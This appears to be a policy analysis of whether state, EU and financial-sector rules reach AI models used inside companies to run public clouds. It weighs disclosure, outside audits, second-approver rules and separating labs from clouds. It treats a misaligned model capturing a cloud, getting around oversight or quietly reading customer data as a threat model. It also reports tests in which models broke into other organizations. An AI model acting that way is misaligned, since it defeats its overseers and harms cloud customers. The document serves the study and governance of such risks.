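When a company uses another company's model to run its cloud, that use can be outside both companies' frameworks. If Amazon uses Claude in AWS, for example, Anthropic's framework doesn't control that use, and Amazon's covers only models that Amazon develops.

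Companies can also weaken their own promises. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some of these pledges now depend on what competitors do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.

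### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish these frameworks and comply with them. The frameworks must cover catastrophic risk from the internal use of a developer's frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The capture of a large cloud could easily meet that definition.

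The developer must also send California's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "very light-touch" in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators. The main weakness is that the state receives the summary without the underlying test results, and the law assigns nobody to verify it, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They add that some duties depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively" in-house, and that the law does not define that word.

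These duties fall on the company that develops the model. If Google lets Gemini change Google Cloud, SB 53 appears to cover this as internal use of Google's own frontier model. If Microsoft lets Claude change Azure, Microsoft didn't develop the model and Anthropic isn't using it internally. On a plain reading, the internal-use rule applies to neither company, although Claude might have the same authority over Azure as Gemini has over Google Cloud. Even Google could describe its approach to internal use in general terms without disclosing whether Gemini can change the control plane.

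New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar rules on internal use. It requires developers to register with the state and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Kwon and Casper note that the state learns from registration which companies to regulate, but not which models those companies use internally.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These audits could give an outsider a reason to examine a developer's model and its cloud together. They would be much less useful if auditors checked only whether a company had followed its own framework, because a company whose framework didn't mention the cloud could pass without anyone examining its cloud.

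### Whether the EU AI Act reaches internal deployment

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, and its definition of that phrase includes a provider's own use. The Act also covers organizations in the EU that use AI systems and foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU.

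A lab could argue, however, that a model it uses only to design its successors falls under one of two exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Kwon and Casper consider the Article 2(6) exemption narrow, because research has to be the sole purpose.

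A model that runs a public cloud would be harder to classify as research. Its daily work would be part of a service that European customers pay for, and its changes to the control plane could take effect on machines in Ireland. The EU AI Act therefore seems more likely to apply to such a model than to a research agent that operates only within a lab's training cluster.

Even if the Act applies, it may require little. Its strict rules for "high-risk" systems cover safety components in managing critical digital infrastructure, which can include clouds. But the Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, and a coding agent that can change the control plane may not count as a safety component. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed postponing these rules, possibly until December 2027.

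A separate set of duties covers the most capable general-purpose models. Under the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, developers describe how they have used a model and expect to use it. Charnock and colleagues quote the code's examples: developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. Using a model to run a cloud would fit the general wording but isn't among the examples.

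### The Commission's planned investigations

The Commission may soon have to take a position on the research exemptions. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* for The Next Web, reported that in October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the tests in which their models broke into other organizations, and that lawyers immediately disputed whether the Act applied to those tests.

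*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption.

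Both companies rent most of their computing, so the Commission would have no particular reason in these cases to consider what a model could do to its developer's own cloud. The outcome would still matter to Google, Microsoft and Amazon. If the Commission can penalize a lab for what happened in a closed test, it would have a stronger case for examining a model that helps to run a live service. If the exemption protects the labs, other developers will have a reason to call as much of their internal use "research" as they can.

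### Rules for clouds that banks depend on

Financial regulators worry that a failure at one cloud could stop many banks at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets European financial authorities designate technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. In November 2025 they designated 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The authorities can demand documents, inspect sites and recommend changes. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it.

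The UK has a similar system for "critical third parties", which came into force in January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, and as of January 2026 it hadn't designated any. A designated supplier must meet standards for managing risks, controlling changes to its systems and handling incidents. It must also test how it would cope with severe disruptions.

Lawmakers wrote both sets of rules mainly to address outages, cyberattacks and excessive dependence on a few companies, not misaligned models inside a supplier. But the wording is broad enough to include such models because it covers anything that could disrupt or compromise the service. A regulator could use the UK standard on controlling changes to ask which models can alter the hypervisor and who approves their work. Under DORA, a regulator could ask for the same information when reviewing how the supplier manages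 risk.

No regulator appears to have publicly used either power to examine a provider's own AI agents. One may have done so privately, since much of this supervision is confidential. Reviews that focus on disruption would also be more likely to reveal an agent that causes outages than one that quietly reads customers' data.

Unlike SB 53, these rules apply to the company that runs the cloud, so they cover both Claude in Azure and Gemini in Google Cloud. They would directly cover a lab that rents cloud capacity only if banks came to depend heavily on the lab's services. But a financial regulator may not have the expertise to judge whether a model is misaligned, and no rule requires it to consult an AI regulator with that expertise.

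### Disclosing what internal models may do

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose the abilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models. Developers would report how long agents work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and which uses they forbid, such as releasing code to live systems without human involvement.

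Their definition of an internal model includes a publicly available model if the company also gives it privileged work, such as maintaining core development and deployment infrastructure. This matters for Google, because many definitions would exclude a publicly available version of Gemini even if it helped run Google's systems.

Disclosure would let outsiders judge whether a company's safeguards match its models' authority, and it is relatively cheap. But it could also help competitors copy the company's methods and help attackers or a misaligned model evade the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers.

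The proposal would treat AI developers that own clouds the same as labs that rent computing power. Its question about human review covers only the training of frontier models, so a cloud owner could answer it fully without mentioning its hypervisor. The proposal could easily also ask every cloud owner which models, including any it has bought, can change its hypervisor, control plane or identity system, and what share of the models' changes a person reviews.

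### Requiring outside audits

An outside auditor could check whether a company's disclosures are true. They could run the same access tests as an internal auditor and would have less reason to overlook a problem that might delay a product. A METR employee found weaknesses at Anthropic, which suggests that a few weeks of skilled testing can reveal things a company has missed.

The main objection is that a thorough audit gives outsiders access to some of the most sensitive software in the world. Annual audits could also miss changes because, as Kwon and Casper point out, companies can alter an internal model continuously, without distinct releases to use as checkpoints. More frequent audits would help, but they would give more people access.

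A rule that covered all internal use would require much more work from an integrated developer, whose auditor would have to trace a model's permissions through a global cloud. An auditor at Anthropic, which rents computing from Amazon, could check Anthropic's own systems but would normally have no right to inspect Amazon's, unless the law also required cloud owners to open their systems.

### Requiring a second approver

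A government could forbid AI models from changing a cloud's most important layers without approval from someone else. Large cloud companies already apply similar rules to some of their staff's work, and a law would stop them from exempting models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for a comparable checkpoint in training, where developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

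The person who approves a change could work for the cloud owner or for someone else. An employee is quicker and knows the system, but has the same managers as the people who want the change. A lab that rents its computing has to deal with a second company, and only an outside approver would replace that check. But human approval already causes delays inside a company, and they would be worse with an outsider, especially during an outage.

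Outsiders could more practically approve changes to what a model is allowed to do than each change the model makes, because reviewing permissions would take much less time. As an invented example, if a cloud owner wanted to expand its models' authority over the most important layers 40 times a month, and an outside reviewer needed three hours for each request, the reviews would take 120 hours a month, less than one full-time job. However, a model could still misuse a permission after an honest reviewer had granted it.

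If the rule applied to public clouds' control planes, it would cover AI developers that run public clouds, as well as cloud companies that train no frontier models. A lab that rents its computing power would be exempt unless the rule also covered the software that runs its training clusters.

### Separating the cloud from the lab

The most drastic remedy would require Google, Microsoft and Amazon to split their AI labs from their cloud businesses. There appears to be no detailed proposal to do this because of misalignment. The argument for a split is that the AI developer and its cloud provider would again be separate companies.

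But separating the lab from the cloud company would not limit what a model may do, because the cloud company could still buy access to the lab's model, as Amazon did when it launched Kiro on Claude. Separation could also weaken the lab's security if the lab moved some of its work to smaller clouds to save money.

A less drastic version would leave ownership unchanged but require separate management. Britain took a similar approach with BT, whose telecommunications rivals depended on its network. In 2018, BT's network business, Openreach, became a legally separate company with its own board, although BT still owns it. A cloud business run this way could have its own security staff and access rules, and its board could refuse to let the parent company's model change the control plane. The parent would still appoint some of the people making that decision and would profit if they allowed the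 change.

Either version would apply only to integrated developers, because labs that rent their computing power have no public cloud to separate. Neither would therefore help if a lab such as OpenAI lost control of its own research cluster. A limit on what any model may change in any public cloud would cover both Google's use of Gemini and Microsoft's use of Claude, without requiring either company to sell anything.
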